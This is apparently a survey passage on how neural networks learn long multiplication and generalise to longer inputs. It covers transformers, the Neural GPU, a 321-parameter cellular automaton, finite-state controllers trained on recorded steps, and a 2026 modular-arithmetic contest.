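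Someone has to design the labels to fit the task. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* by using no position codes. Their network first learns short problems with written steps. It then answers slightly longer ones, and the training program adds those answers to the training data and repeats the process. For multiplication, they also had to filter the answers by length and majority vote, because errors otherwise built up from round to round. This isn't length generalisation in the strict sense, because the final network has trained on the longer problems, using its own answers.

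| Multiplier | Size | Correct answers supplied up to | Reached | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position coupling | 2 or more layers | 40 × 2 digits | at least 100 × 2 | |
| Abacus embeddings | 4 layers, run 4 times | 15 × 15 | 15 × 15 | nearly 100% |
| Written rows, three labels | 6 layers, 63 million parameters | 10 × 10 | 20 × 15 | at least 78.55% (median of four runs) |
| Self-training | 6 layers, 14 million parameters | 5 × 5 | 9 × 9 | nearly 100% |

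Fewer than 63 million parameters may be enough. When Cho and colleagues used the same approach to add as many as 30 numbers of as many as 30 digits each, a network with two layers and two heads per layer got at least 90% right at every problem size, while the six-layer network's accuracy fell as low as 67.8%. They don't report this comparison for multiplication.

### What "two to three times" means

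Cho and colleagues summarise their results as generalisation to about two to three times the trained length. For addition, they went from 10 digits to 30, which is three times the trained length. For multiplication, they quote accuracy with one factor twice as long as in training and the other 1.5 times as long, which triples the number of partial products from 100 to 300.

This is good evidence that the network hasn't learned a separate solution for each length. In the paper's format, a 20 × 15 product takes about 870 tokens of rows and totals, compared with about 330 for the longest trained problems. If every token has to be right, an average of one error per 3,600 tokens would lower exact match to 78.55%. The individual steps must therefore be very reliable, even well beyond the trained length.

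It is less clear whether the network has learned a rule that holds at any length. It may have learned the right rule but make occasional errors, or its rule may get less accurate as the numbers get longer. Exact match falls with length in both cases, so the error rate per token is the better measure. At one error per 3,600 tokens, the network should get only about 91% of the products of two 10-digit numbers right. If it gets nearly all of them right, its error rate is lower on these products than on longer ones, which would be evidence against a general rule.

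The network had to learn to multiply by one digit, add two numbers and use the labels. That is a real achievement, but it does not show that the network discovered long multiplication, because the written steps supply the order of the work and the labels show which digits go together.

Other designs generalize much further than transformers. The controllers of Papazov and colleagues and a tool-using recurrent model in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) multiply numbers of up to 1,000 digits, and Wei's 321-parameter network reaches 683 times its trained length. Each had different help, so we can't rank the architectures by these figures. In a fairer comparison in *To Infinity and Beyond*, transformers trained on the same steps and tool calls generally handled longer problems less well than the recurrent model did.

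### Exact answers with 280 parameters

A transformer can give exact answers far beyond its training range if its design includes enough of the procedure. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a 280-parameter transformer that evaluates logical expressions. On each pass it replaces the most deeply nested brackets with their values, so ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) becomes (1 AND 1) and then 1.

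The model was trained on expressions with one or two levels of brackets and tested on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. It got them all right, including the longest, which had 7,441 tokens. Nine of the ten training runs produced an exact solution.

The design builds in much of this procedure. The network keeps a running count of opening and closing brackets, works only on the deepest ones, confines attention to one pair of brackets at a time, and stops when no brackets are left. The design also restricts the counting weights to −1, 0 and 1, and the attention weights to 0 and 1. The network has to learn from training which symbols are brackets, which ones to combine, and the truth tables for AND, OR and NOT.

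The built-in parts matter a lot. Ito and colleagues gave ordinary looped transformers, which lack these parts, the same training data and the correct number of passes. With learned position codes, their accuracy was 100% at depth 2 but only 55% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%.

A version with 924 parameters does arithmetic on single digits and keeps only the last digit of the result, so ((2 + 3) × 4) gives 0. The expressions can be nested more deeply, but their numbers never get longer. The model learns the last digit of every entry in the times table but never has to carry. Ito and colleagues say it doesn't directly support long addition with carries, which long multiplication also needs.

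## One local rule applied over and over

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same rule. Each cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its nearest neighbours. Longer numbers need more cells and more updates, but the rule can stay the same. Because the rule uses only neighbouring cells, it also doesn't have to handle the new distances that cause problems for transformers, including looped ones.

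### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, built a neural version of a cellular automaton and taught it binary multiplication. Their network, the Neural GPU, works on a strip four cells wide. It starts with the two factors written along one edge, units first, so two 20-bit numbers and the sign between them take up 41 positions. Each cell holds a list of 24 numbers, s, which the network updates by a formula of this form:

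$$s_{\text{new}} = u \cdot s + (1-u)\cdot c$$

The network computes the candidate values c and the gate u from the 3 × 3 block around the cell it is updating. When u is close to 1, the cell keeps its old value. Each step applies two such layers, and the number of steps equals the number of positions. The network then reads the product from the edge where the factors were. The two layers have about 31,000 parameters in total, however long the numbers are.

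Training used only problems and answers, with 10,000 examples for each length up to 20 bits. It moved on to longer numbers once the network mastered shorter ones. To make training easier, Kaiser and Sutskever began with six sets of parameters, used in turn at successive steps, and gradually forced them to become identical. The best networks made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. A recurrent network with attention and about 200,000 parameters couldn't learn even the 20-bit problems.

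Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks with different settings and random starting points, and only a few still worked perfectly at 2,000 bits. Many more worked at 40 or 200 bits. Training on decimal multiplication failed altogether, even with 128 numbers per cell.

### Errors that random tests miss

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) taught the Neural GPU decimal multiplication by training it in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. This worked with 128 numbers per cell, or about 0.9 million parameters by the original design's formula. Training directly in base 10 failed with 128 numbers per cell and was unreliable even with 512.

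One of the resulting networks correctly multiplied more than 99% of random pairs of 100-digit numbers. It could also multiply 2 × 2, but when each 2 was padded with 99 leading zeros, it wrote a block of stray digits in the middle of the zeros. Another network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded this way. Random 100-digit numbers almost never begin with long runs of zeros, so random tests were unlikely to reveal the fault.

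Long carries were a more persistent problem. In binary addition, the chance that a carry passes through k places falls as 2⁻ᵏ, so random problems almost never include one longer than about 20 places. The networks typically failed on longer carries. When Price and colleagues added long carries to the training data of 20-digit numbers, the networks usually learned carries of length 20 but not 30.

They also trained 1,121 decimal adders that differed only in their random seed. In 94% of them, the error rate passed 50% at carries of 7 to 9 digits. About 5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, it would take 200 million attempts to find one that could handle 1,000 digits. The networks that failed at 7 to 9 digits had almost certainly learned a rule that covers the common cases instead of learning addition.

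*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* made training much more reliable. Its networks learned binary multiplication in about 800 training steps, compared with 30,000 for the original. The most important change replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise linear ones that reach their limits exactly, and added a penalty that keeps units from getting stuck at those limits. For decimal multiplication, five networks trained on five-digit numbers written in binary-coded digits, and two of them got over 99% of the output bits right on 50-digit numbers. Each product has 400 bits in this format, so an error rate just under 1% could still mean several wrong bits per product. Most of the binary networks also made occasional mistakes on short numbers, sometimes on problems from the training data.

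### A grid of products

Wei's 2026 automaton, the 321-parameter network, works with exact whole numbers and performs a much simpler task. Its input is a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds the binary partial product $a_i b_j$. Partial products with the same place value, i + j, lie along a diagonal from upper right to lower left, rather than in a column as in long multiplication.

At each step, every value moves one cell down and one to the left, which leaves i + j unchanged, until it reaches column 0. There the values pile up. If $v_{i,j}$ is the value in a cell, the rule is

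$$v'_{i,j} = v_{i-1,j+1}\quad (j \ge 1)$$

$$v'_{i,0} = (v_{i,0} \bmod 2) + \left\lfloor \frac{v_{i-1,0}}{2} \right\rfloor + v_{i-1,1}$$

A cell in column 0 keeps its remainder after division by two, then adds the carry from the cell above and the value from the upper right. The calculation ends when the grid stops changing. Column 0 then contains the product in binary, with the units bit at the top.

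This rule always gives the right answer. If the value in cell $(i,j)$ is multiplied by $2^{i+j}$, as in ordinary place value, the grid's starting total is the product of the two numbers. Moving a value along a diagonal doesn't change the total, and neither does replacing a 2 in one cell with a 1 in the next cell down. When the grid stops changing, every cell outside column 0 is 0 and column 0 contains only 0s and 1s, so column 0 is the product in binary.

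For 5 × 7, the factors are 101 and 111 in binary. Rows 0 and 2 of the grid start with a 1 in each of the three columns, and all other cells start at 0. Column 0 then changes as follows:

| Step | Column 0, from the top | Value of column 0 | Value still to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 1 2 1 1 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 2 1 0 | 35 | 0 |
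| 4 | 1 1 0 0 2 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 35 | 0 |

The result, read from the bottom up, is 100011, or 35. The table also shows that the automaton follows the schoolbook method. It starts with 5 × 1, adds 5 × 2 at step 1 and adds 5 × 4 at step 2. Unlike a person, it adds each new row without first finishing the carries from the previous one. The last three steps only move a carry downwards.

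### What the 321 parameters do

The network computes the change in each cell from two numbers for every cell in the surrounding 3 × 3 block: the value v and cos(πv). Its 16 hidden units therefore have 18 inputs each. One output unit combines them:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 16 × (2 × 9 + 1) | 304 |
| Output | 16 + 1 | 17 |
| Total | | 321 |

The program adds the output to the cell's old value, rounds to the nearest whole number and replaces any negative result with 0. Rounding removes any error of less than one half, so such errors can't build up over thousands of steps. The Neural GPU's cells had no such correction.

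The cosine is a bigger help than it looks. It is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so it gives the network the remainder after division by two. The carry is then a plain weighted sum:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v}{2} \right\rfloor = \frac{v}{2} - \frac{1-\cos \pi v}{4}$$

Weighted sums handle two operations in long multiplication badly, multiplying two digits and taking remainders. Here the grid supplies the digit products and the cosine supplies the remainders, so the network only has to learn to add and move values, and that column 0 follows a different rule. It can probably recognise that column by the edge of the grid, because convolutions usually treat missing neighbours as zeros and cos(πv) is never 0 in a cell inside the grid.

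Wei also tried other sizes, with ten random starting points each:

| Hidden units | Parameters | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 3 |
| 8 | 161 | 9 |
| 16 | 321 | 10 |
| 32 | 641 | 10 |

So 321 is the smallest size that always worked in these tests, but an 81-parameter network can also learn the rule. Wei considers 81 close to the theoretical minimum. Half that number is enough if the weights are set by hand and missing neighbours count as zeros, as a short construction, which is not in his paper, shows. Write c for cos(πv), and use U, UR and L for the neighbours above, to the upper right and to the left:

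$$h_1 = \max(0,\; v_{UR} - v + 3)$$

$$h_2 = \max\left(0,\; \tfrac14 - \tfrac{c}{2} + \tfrac{v_U}{2} + \tfrac{c_U}{4} - c_L - 2v_L\right)$$

$$v' = \text{round}(v + h_1 + h_2 - 3)$$

The unit $h_1$ moves values along the diagonal. In column 0, $h_2$ adds the remainder and the incoming carry. It is 0 everywhere else, because any real neighbour on the left makes $c_L + 2v_L$ at least 1. In Wei's architecture, two hidden units take 41 parameters, and only 12 need to be nonzero. Training might not find such a network, since seven of the ten runs failed even with four units.

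### Training on single steps

Wei trained the automaton on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It learned from the correct next value of every cell, so it never had to infer the intermediate grids from the final answer. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026), which applies the same approach to addition, acknowledges that training takes only seconds because a ready-made rule supplies the target for each step. Wei expects that training with only longer-range targets would have to work backwards through the whole sequence of steps and require more computation.

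The Neural GPU had to learn from answers alone, which is harder, so the gap between its 31,000 parameters and Wei's 321 is weak evidence of which design is more efficient.

After training, the automaton got every sampled product right at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits, or 683 times the longest training length. At that length, the grid starts with 16.8 million partial products, compared with 8,192 bits in the two factors. Column 0 has to hold the whole product, so the grid needs 8,192 rows, and the calculation's 4,106 steps require about 138 billion cell updates.

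Wei tested five other networks with the same grids, training method and loop. Three were transformers with 6,625 parameters each. The fourth was a 4,577-parameter Mamba, a sequence model that carries a running state, and the fifth was a 129-parameter multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feedforward network. None of them could multiply longer numbers by repeating the step they had learned.

This is weaker evidence for the automaton's design than it appears. The MLP processes each cell separately, so it can't move a value from one cell to another, however it is trained. One of the transformers attends to the whole grid without position codes, so it must give the same update to any two cells with the same value and can't do the task either. The other two transformers and Mamba are stronger comparisons. But Wei doesn't report results for a transformer restricted to the same 3 × 3 block, which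 would show whether the problem is attention itself or only that it covers the whole grid.

In the online version of the paper, Wei says that the automaton multiplied decimal numbers of up to 4,096 digits and that a transformer on the grid reached about ten times its trained length. But according to the paper itself, the experiments cover only binary numbers and all the alternatives failed. The paper's account is more detailed, and its layer sizes add up to exactly 321, but the comparison needs independent replication.

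### Is the distance only in the layout?

Wei formally defines a "mirage" to support his side of the dispute with Bai and colleagues over long-range dependence. A task is a mirage if it has long-range dependence in one layout but only local dependence in another, and a program can convert between the two reversibly and in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length).

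The definition doesn't limit what the conversion may compute, so the conversion could multiply the two numbers and write the answer next to them. This conversion is reversible and fast, and in the new layout every output digit depends on a single cell. Under this definition, any task with a reasonably fast algorithm is local.

The grid conversion does much less than that, but it still pairs up and multiplies all the digits before the network starts.

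Wei's measure of distance has another problem. The online version defines a task's range as the greatest distance between two cells that jointly determine an output, and in the grid that distance still grows with the length of the numbers. Only the individual steps are local, and steps can also be local in a line of cells. Kaiser and Sutskever trained a Neural GPU one cell wide, with 64 numbers per cell, which multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without a product grid or a second dimension. Its input was the two factors written one after the other. Repeated local steps therefore seem to matter more than the shape of the layout.

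Bringing related digits closer together doesn't always help, either. When Price and colleagues placed digits of equal place value side by side in the Neural GPU's input, binary addition became easier to learn but binary multiplication became harder.

Wei would probably reply that his point is precisely that the remaining task is simple. He argues that if multiplication were intrinsically complex, no network with 321 parameters could do it at this scale in any encoding. This doesn't follow, because an encoding can take over part of the complexity. He does concede that the space the grid needs grows with the square of the length. Wei also says that his architecture should resemble the Neural GPU, because he derived from general principles what earlier researchers had found by trial and error.

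His argument is strongest for binary numbers, where nearly all the difficulty lies in adding the partial products. The automaton does this addition itself, but it learned from a teacher that had already broken the work into single steps. For decimal numbers, Wei expects the encoding to be more complicated but the rule to stay local. He is right about the rule, but cos(πv) only separates odd from even, so a decimal version would need other inputs or more hidden units to compute the remainder after division by ten.

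### Checking every local pattern

Wei tested the trained network on samples, but the rule is simple enough to check completely. The argument below is not in his paper.

Every cell starts at 0 or 1. Outside column 0, values only move, so every cell there still holds 0 or 1. In column 0, if no cell is above 3 at one step, each cell's next value is the sum of a remainder, a carry and an arriving value, each at most 1. That sum is at most 3, so column 0 never holds a value above 3, however long the numbers are.

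The network's output for a cell depends only on the 3 × 3 block around it, which leaves a limited number of cases:

| Position of the centre cell | Possible blocks |
|---|---|
| Column 0 | 4³ × 2³ = 512 |
| Column 1 | 4³ × 2⁶ = 4,096 |
| Further right | 2⁹ = 512 |
| Top, bottom and right edges | 864 |
| Total | 5,984 |

Very narrow grids add a few more blocks. A computer could run the network on all these blocks in well under a second and compare each result with the rule. If they all matched, the network would multiply binary numbers of every length correctly. The only remaining risk would be that different hardware computes slightly different decimals, which matters only where an output is close to the boundary between two whole numbers. If some blocks didn't match, one would still have to find out whether they can occur in a real multiplication.

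The same reasoning makes the 683-fold generalisation less surprising. Longer numbers only give the network more instances of the same few thousand situations, without larger values or new distances.

Wei reports no exhaustive check for multiplication and no tests on structured numbers, though his addition paper tested the worst case, a row of 1s plus 1, at lengths of up to a million bits. A similar case for multiplication is 43 × 48, or 101011 × 110000 in binary. The last two rows to arrive in column 0 start a carry that travels to the top digit, so the calculation takes 11 steps, the maximum for two 6-bit numbers. The corresponding pair of 4,096-bit numbers would take 8,191 steps. The reported 4,106 steps are typical of random pairs, whose carries stop soon after the last row arrives. The GitHub account sead-nca lists a public repository for the 321-parameter automaton, so other researchers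 may be able to run both tests.

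## Networks that learn the steps of a procedure

Every cell in Wei's automaton applies the same rule at every step, so there is no need to choose where to work next. People multiplying on paper keep a digit and a carry in mind, look at one place on the page, write something, and then decide where to move next or whether they have finished. Programmers call these decisions control flow, and Papazov and colleagues trained networks to handle them. Entrants in a 2026 contest instead wrote the control flow by hand and trained networks only for the small operations inside it.

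### A controller that reads one cell at a time

Papazov and colleagues' network controls a pointer on a grid that has no edges. At the start, one row holds the problem, such as 101 × 11, and every other cell is blank. At each step, the network reads the symbol in the pointer's cell, writes a symbol there, and then either moves the pointer one cell left, right, up or down, or stops. When it stops, only the product should remain on the grid.

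A machine that does this with a fixed number of internal states is called a finite-state transducer. Apart from the grid, its state is its only memory. For example, a machine with two states can add 1 to a binary number, starting at the units digit and moving left:

| Symbol read | In state "carry" | In state "done" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write 1, switch to "done" | Write 0, stay in "done" |
| 1 | Write 0, stay in "carry" | Write 1, stay in "done" |

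It starts in the "carry" state. Given 1011, it reads 1, 1, 0, 1 from right to left and writes 0, 0, 1, 1, which gives 1100. It changes the first two 1s it reads to 0 but leaves the last 1 unchanged, so the symbol alone doesn't determine what it writes.

The differentiable finite-state transducer that Papazov and colleagues introduced replaces the state with a list of d numbers, h. It has three matrices for each symbol x. The first, A[x], updates the list at every step:

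$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$$

The other two score the possible actions, using the list from before the update. Multiplying that list by B[x] gives one score for each symbol the controller could write, and multiplying it by C[x] gives one for each move. The controller takes the highest-scoring option of each kind. In the example, "carry" could be the list (1, 0) and "done" the list (0, 1). Reading a 1 leaves the state unchanged and reading a 0 always leads to "done", so the update matrices are

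$$A[1]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A[0]=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In this way, d numbers can represent any machine with d states. The network has no activation functions, and its only nonlinear operations are choosing a matrix according to the symbol and picking the highest score.

With k symbols and r possible moves, A has kd² numbers, B has k²d and C has krd. The starting state adds another d, for a total of

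$$kd(k+d+r)+d$$

Both multipliers have five moves, counting the stop. Their sizes are:

| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, k (digits, ×, blank) | 4 | 12 |
| Numbers in the state, d | 32 | 108 |
| Updating the state, A | 4,096 | 139,968 |
| Choosing what to write, B | 512 | 15,552 |
| Choosing where to move, C | 640 | 6,480 |
| Starting state | 32 | 108 |
| Total parameters | 5,280 | 162,108 |

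Papazov and colleagues set d to the number of states in the hand-built machine that the network learns from. Decimal multiplication probably needs more states than binary because the machine has to store more. When it multiplies a row by 9, the carry can be anything from 0 to 8, whereas multiplying a row by a binary digit never produces a carry.

These sizes aren't minimums. For binary addition, the hand-built machine has 11 states, but a network with d = 8 worked, which has 552 parameters by the formula. A network with d = 5 failed. Papazov and colleagues don't report smaller networks of this kind for multiplication.

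### Learning from recorded actions

The training data are recordings of the hand-built machine, called the expert, carrying out the schoolbook method. For every step, a recording shows the symbol the expert read, the symbol it wrote and the move it made, but not its state. The network learns to predict the next write and move, which requires it to infer the information held in the expert's state.

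Papazov and colleagues compare this to students watching a teacher at a blackboard, where they can see the chalk move but not what the teacher is thinking. Wei's training data have no such hidden information, because the visible cells around each position fully determine its next value.

The binary training set contains 100 recordings, covering all four pairs of single digits and 96 random pairs of numbers with up to five digits. The decimal set contains 10,000, including all 100 pairs of single digits. There are 12.3 billion decimal pairs of up to five digits, counting numbers with leading zeros separately, so the network trains on fewer than one in a million. Every step in a recording is a labelled example, which makes the binary task easier than learning from only 100 labelled examples. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, the recordings for multiplication have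 up to 464 steps, so 100 recordings could contain as many as 46,400 labelled actions.

### What answers alone cannot teach

Papazov and colleagues justify the recordings partly with a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. The theorem concerns a learning program that sees a function's input-output pairs one at a time and revises its guess about the function after each pair. The program succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct guess and never changes it. Gold proved that no program can succeed for every computable function.

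For any given learner, the standard argument constructs a computable function that the learner fails to learn. However many values the learner has seen, at least two different computable functions agree with all of them. To learn both, the learner must end up with a different guess for each, so at least one of them will make it change its current guess after finitely many more values. An adversary can search for values that force such a change, add them to the function, and repeat. The resulting function is computable because the search is, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

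The theorem still holds if the learner can choose which inputs to ask about. But it covers only learners that must handle every computable function, and Papazov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out learning a particular function from answers alone. The Neural GPU learned binary multiplication that way.

Learning from recordings of actions avoids Gold's result because the learner can check any finite-state machine against them, one step at a time. It could list the machines in order of size and choose the first that fits every recording so far. In the limit, this finds a machine that behaves like the expert. A similar search using only inputs and outputs can get stuck, because a candidate program may run forever without producing an answer to check.

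Going through the list takes exponential time, so it isn't practical. Papazov and Flammarion also proved in 2025 that no method can learn every such expert from recordings whose number and length both grow only polynomially with the number of states. So the theory shows that the recordings contain enough information in the long run, but experiments are needed to find out whether gradient descent will find the right machine from 100 of them.

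### Fifteen million correct steps

The best binary and decimal controllers made no errors in tests on 1,000-digit numbers, the longest that Papazov and colleagues tried. Each test used ten random pairs. A stricter test added every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, four in binary and 100 in decimal. To pass, the controller had to match the expert's write and move at every step, and multiplying two numbers made of a thousand 9s takes 15,012,991 steps. The 2025 version stopped at 600 binary or 180 decimal digits because the computer ran out of memory.

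Papazov and colleagues tried nine training schedules for each task, but only three binary and two decimal multipliers passed the strict test at 1,000 digits. In binary addition, all nine networks passed random tests at 5,000 digits, but four of them failed tests with repeated digits.

Two standard recurrent networks learned binary multiplication from the same kind of recordings and passed the same tests. One was a plain recurrent network with 5,129 parameters, slightly fewer than the transducer, and the other was a gated recurrent unit with 14,089 parameters, some of which control what it remembers. Binary multiplication therefore doesn't require the transducer's unusual design. The grid and the recordings probably matter more, though these runs differed in too many settings to compare the networks fairly.

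It is surprising that gradient descent finds a general rule. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 38-state machine that matches the expert on every binary multiplication of up to five digits but stops too early on some longer ones, so no amount of training data of up to five digits can rule it out. They also trained six networks, using a variant of the transducer with 64 or 96 numbers in its state, which is enough to represent the faulty machine. Five of the six passed the strict test at 1,000 digits. Gradient descent seems to favour the general rule, but nobody has yet explained why.

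### Extracting a discrete machine

Longer tests can't show that a controller is always right. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two grid machines and calculate a length up to which testing would be enough. A proof has to use the structure of the particular controller, but a network's state, made up of 32 numbers of 32 bits each, can take up to 2¹⁰²⁴ values, far too many to examine. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a much smaller discrete machine from the trained network.

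They ran the controller on sample problems, recorded its state after each step, and grouped states that were close together. Each group became one state of the discrete machine. If reading the same symbol led from one group to several others, they merged those groups. If two states in a group led to different actions, the groups were too coarse, so they halved the distance used for grouping and started again. The procedure does not use the expert's states.

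| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Sample problems | 100 | 2,000 |
| States in the expert | 32 | 108 |
| States extracted | 70 | 195 |
| States after removing duplicates | 61 | 182 |

The extracted machines have more states than the experts but behave the same way, so the networks learned to divide the work among states differently.

The variant with the larger state makes extraction easier. It converts each column of its matrices into the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others. After normal training, Papazov and colleagues added a penalty that pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, then kept only the most likely transition in each column. This produced a 52-state binary multiplier. The variant couldn't learn decimal multiplication because its probabilities became extreme too early and the gradient vanished.

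### What the proofs cover

Papazov and colleagues prove that the extracted machines take exactly the same actions as the experts on every pair of non-empty numbers of any length. The proofs match each stage of the extracted machine's work to a stage of the expert's. The two start in matching stages, and every possible move takes them to matching stages, so by induction they never diverge. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked the arguments. Separate programs check the finite lists of transitions that the proofs rely on.

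The proofs cover the trained networks only under additional assumptions. For the ordinary transducer, the assumption is that every further multiplication, however long, would follow paths already in the extracted machine. This is supported by the fact that the machine stopped changing as more sample problems were added. For binary multiplication, it didn't change after the 42nd of 100 samples. For decimal multiplication, it last changed at the 1,870th of 2,000, leaving only 130 samples as evidence that it was complete.

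For the probability-based network, the assumption is that its state always stays within a small distance ε of a pure state, one in which a single entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If μ is the smallest lead that the right action has over any other in a pure state, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score, the network always chooses the right action when

$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

Papazov and colleagues support both assumptions with measurements but haven't proved either one. They have proved without assumptions only that the 61-state machine extracted from the 5,280-parameter network is exact, so the claim of "exact learning" for the network itself still depends on the assumptions. This may not matter in practice, since anyone who wants guaranteed correct products can run the extracted machine, but it matters for the question of how small an exact neural multiplier can be.

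They used the same recipe to train a controller with 4,335 parameters to simulate other machines by reading a program from the grid and running it on an input written below. The machine extracted from this controller can provably run any program for a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that uses only 0, 1 and blanks. Such a program could multiply two binary numbers, so the extracted machine could multiply even though the network never saw a multiplication in training. The multiplication algorithm would come from whoever wrote the program.

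### A contest in modular multiplication

In June 2026, the SAIR Foundation launched a contest for neural networks that compute the remainder ab mod p for a prime p. The mathematician Terence Tao organised it with Alberto Alfarano, François Charton, Yongzheng Jia, Kristin Lauter, Cathy Li and Emily Wenger. In *Modular Arithmetic Challenge*, Tao (2026) explains that networks can do this very accurately for numbers of about 10 bits but struggle with larger ones, and that the contest tests how far they can scale.

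The largest scored primes have 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, which is too large for the discrete-logarithm method of the one-layer networks. The task also includes ordinary multiplication as a special case, because the remainder is the product itself when p is larger than ab. For example, the prime 100,000,007 is larger than the product of any two four-digit numbers.

Entrants may convert each input into a convenient form, but Tao says the main computation has to be neural. The weights don't have to come from ordinary training. The rules limit size and running time but place few other restrictions on the design.

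The contest has ten scored tiers. Tier 1 uses only the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, tier 4 goes up to 32 bits, tier 7 up to 256 and tier 10 up to 2,048. An unscored tier 0 tests ordinary multiplication. According to the description of *horner_rnn*, one of the entries, the networks have 300 seconds for 1,100 problems. The contest ranks networks first by the highest tier in which they get at least 90% right, then by overall accuracy.

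The entrants reported all the scores below, and none is an official final ranking. Some entrants ran the official scoring program on their own computers, as the description of *bitserial-modmul-v7 (tier 9, L=1024)* states. Others, including the *mac-3* team, reported results from the contest's online playground.

### Inside an entry with 37,767 parameters

One of the smallest entries to report a perfect score is *Carry-save Montgomery modular multiplication (SAIR Modular Arithmetic Challenge)*, whose accompanying paper comes from the Recognition Physics Institute. It relies on Montgomery multiplication, a method from 1985 that finds remainders without division. The method goes through the bits of a, starting with the units. For each bit, it does three things to a running total:

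1. Add b if the bit is 1.
2. Add p if the total is now odd. This doesn't change the remainder.
3. Halve the total, which is now even.

For 7 × 9 mod 11, with 7 written as 0111, the total changes like this:

| Bit of 7 | After adding 9 or 0 | After adding 11 if odd | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The result is 6 instead of 8, the remainder when 63 is divided by 11, because the method has halved the total four times, which divides it by 16. A second pass corrects this by multiplying 6 by 3, the remainder when 16² is divided by 11, in the same way. This pass multiplies by 16² and divides by 16, so the result is 8.

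The method suits small trained parts because it only has to check whether the total is odd, which depends on the lowest bit. In ordinary addition, however, a carry can run through the whole number, so the entry stores the total as two rows of bits and never fully adds them. To add 1 to 15, for example, it stores 1110 and 0010, or 14 and 2. Each carry moves one place and is stored there, so a new bit depends only on nearby bits, as in Wei's automaton.

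Four trained parts, which the entry calls cells, do this work:

| Cell | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tick | Check whether the total is odd and carry out one step of the method at each bit position | 32,800 |
| Fold | Combine the two rows into one ordinary binary number | 3,394 |
| Compare | Check whether the result is at least p | 291 |
| Subtraction | Prepare to subtract p if it is | 1,282 |
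| Total | | 37,767 |

The tick cell, which has 87% of the parameters, is a lookup table. Its input is 14 bits, probably three neighbouring bits from each of b, p and the two rows, plus the current bit of a and a bit for whether the total is odd. The table stores two numbers for each of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible patterns, and another 32 numbers handle the odd-or-even check. Training fills in the table from a list of the right outputs. Learning one row of the table gives no information about the others, so this cell can't generalise from examples. The entry works on long numbers because the program applies the same table at every position.

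A table is also an inefficient way to store this rule. By a rough count, a small circuit of threshold units with hand-set weights could replace the main table using fewer than a hundred numbers, so 37,767 is a poor guide to how small such an entry could be.

Besides repeating a step, the surrounding program runs the two passes, sets the number of steps, and decides when the fold cell has finished. It also uses ordinary arithmetic to compute the remainders of a and b and the constant for the second pass. None of these calculations involves both a and b, so none can produce their product.

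The entry reports 100 out of 100 in every scored tier in two runs with different random problems. In tier 0, where it multiplies without any reduction, it got 70 out of 100. The other 30 problems used primes longer than its 2,174-bit limit, and it didn't attempt them.

### Checking every possible input

The designers tested each of the four cells on every possible input. A cell that takes in 14 bits has only 16,384 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Nobody could test the whole network this way, because three 2,048-bit numbers can be combined in about 2⁶¹⁴⁴ ways. Checking every input in the same way would settle whether Wei's automaton is exact.

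Showing that the whole calculation is right also requires showing that each cell receives only inputs from its checked list, and that the procedure gives ab mod p whenever every cell is right. The first condition holds if the program converts each output to exactly 0 or 1 before passing it on. For the second, which concerns Montgomery multiplication, the entry includes a proof written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

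Papazov and colleagues can't use this shortcut on their trained network, because its state is a list of decimals that aren't rounded between steps. They first have to extract a discrete machine from the network, which the contest entry doesn't require because its state is already discrete.

The 37,767-parameter entry also shows that ordinary tests can miss a useless part. Its designers gave one cell at a time random weights to see whether the answers depended on it. With a random tick cell, accuracy fell to 0% on 32-bit and 256-bit primes, but with a random compare cell it still reached 69% in one of three attempts on 256-bit primes. Random problems almost never require the final subtraction, so a wrong comparison often doesn't change the answer. The designers therefore added problems with small answers, which do require the subtraction.

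### Larger entries that do more of the work

*Uniform-Transition Learned Modular Arithmetic* has 68,406 parameters, almost twice as many, but its program does less because it passes the original bits of a and b to the network without first reducing them modulo p. The network processes every bit with the same learned step, which combines small tables for carries, comparisons and borrowing. Training used only these tables, never a complete modular product. The designer checked all 15,387 table entries and reports that the network solved all 1,000 scored problems. Some of the extra 30,639 parameters may do work that the smaller entry leaves to ordinary arithmetic, so the two sizes aren't directly comparable.

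In *horner_rnn*, each trained step does much more. The program feeds in the bits of a from the top, and the network updates a full-length number t:

$$t \leftarrow (2t + a_k b) \bmod p$$

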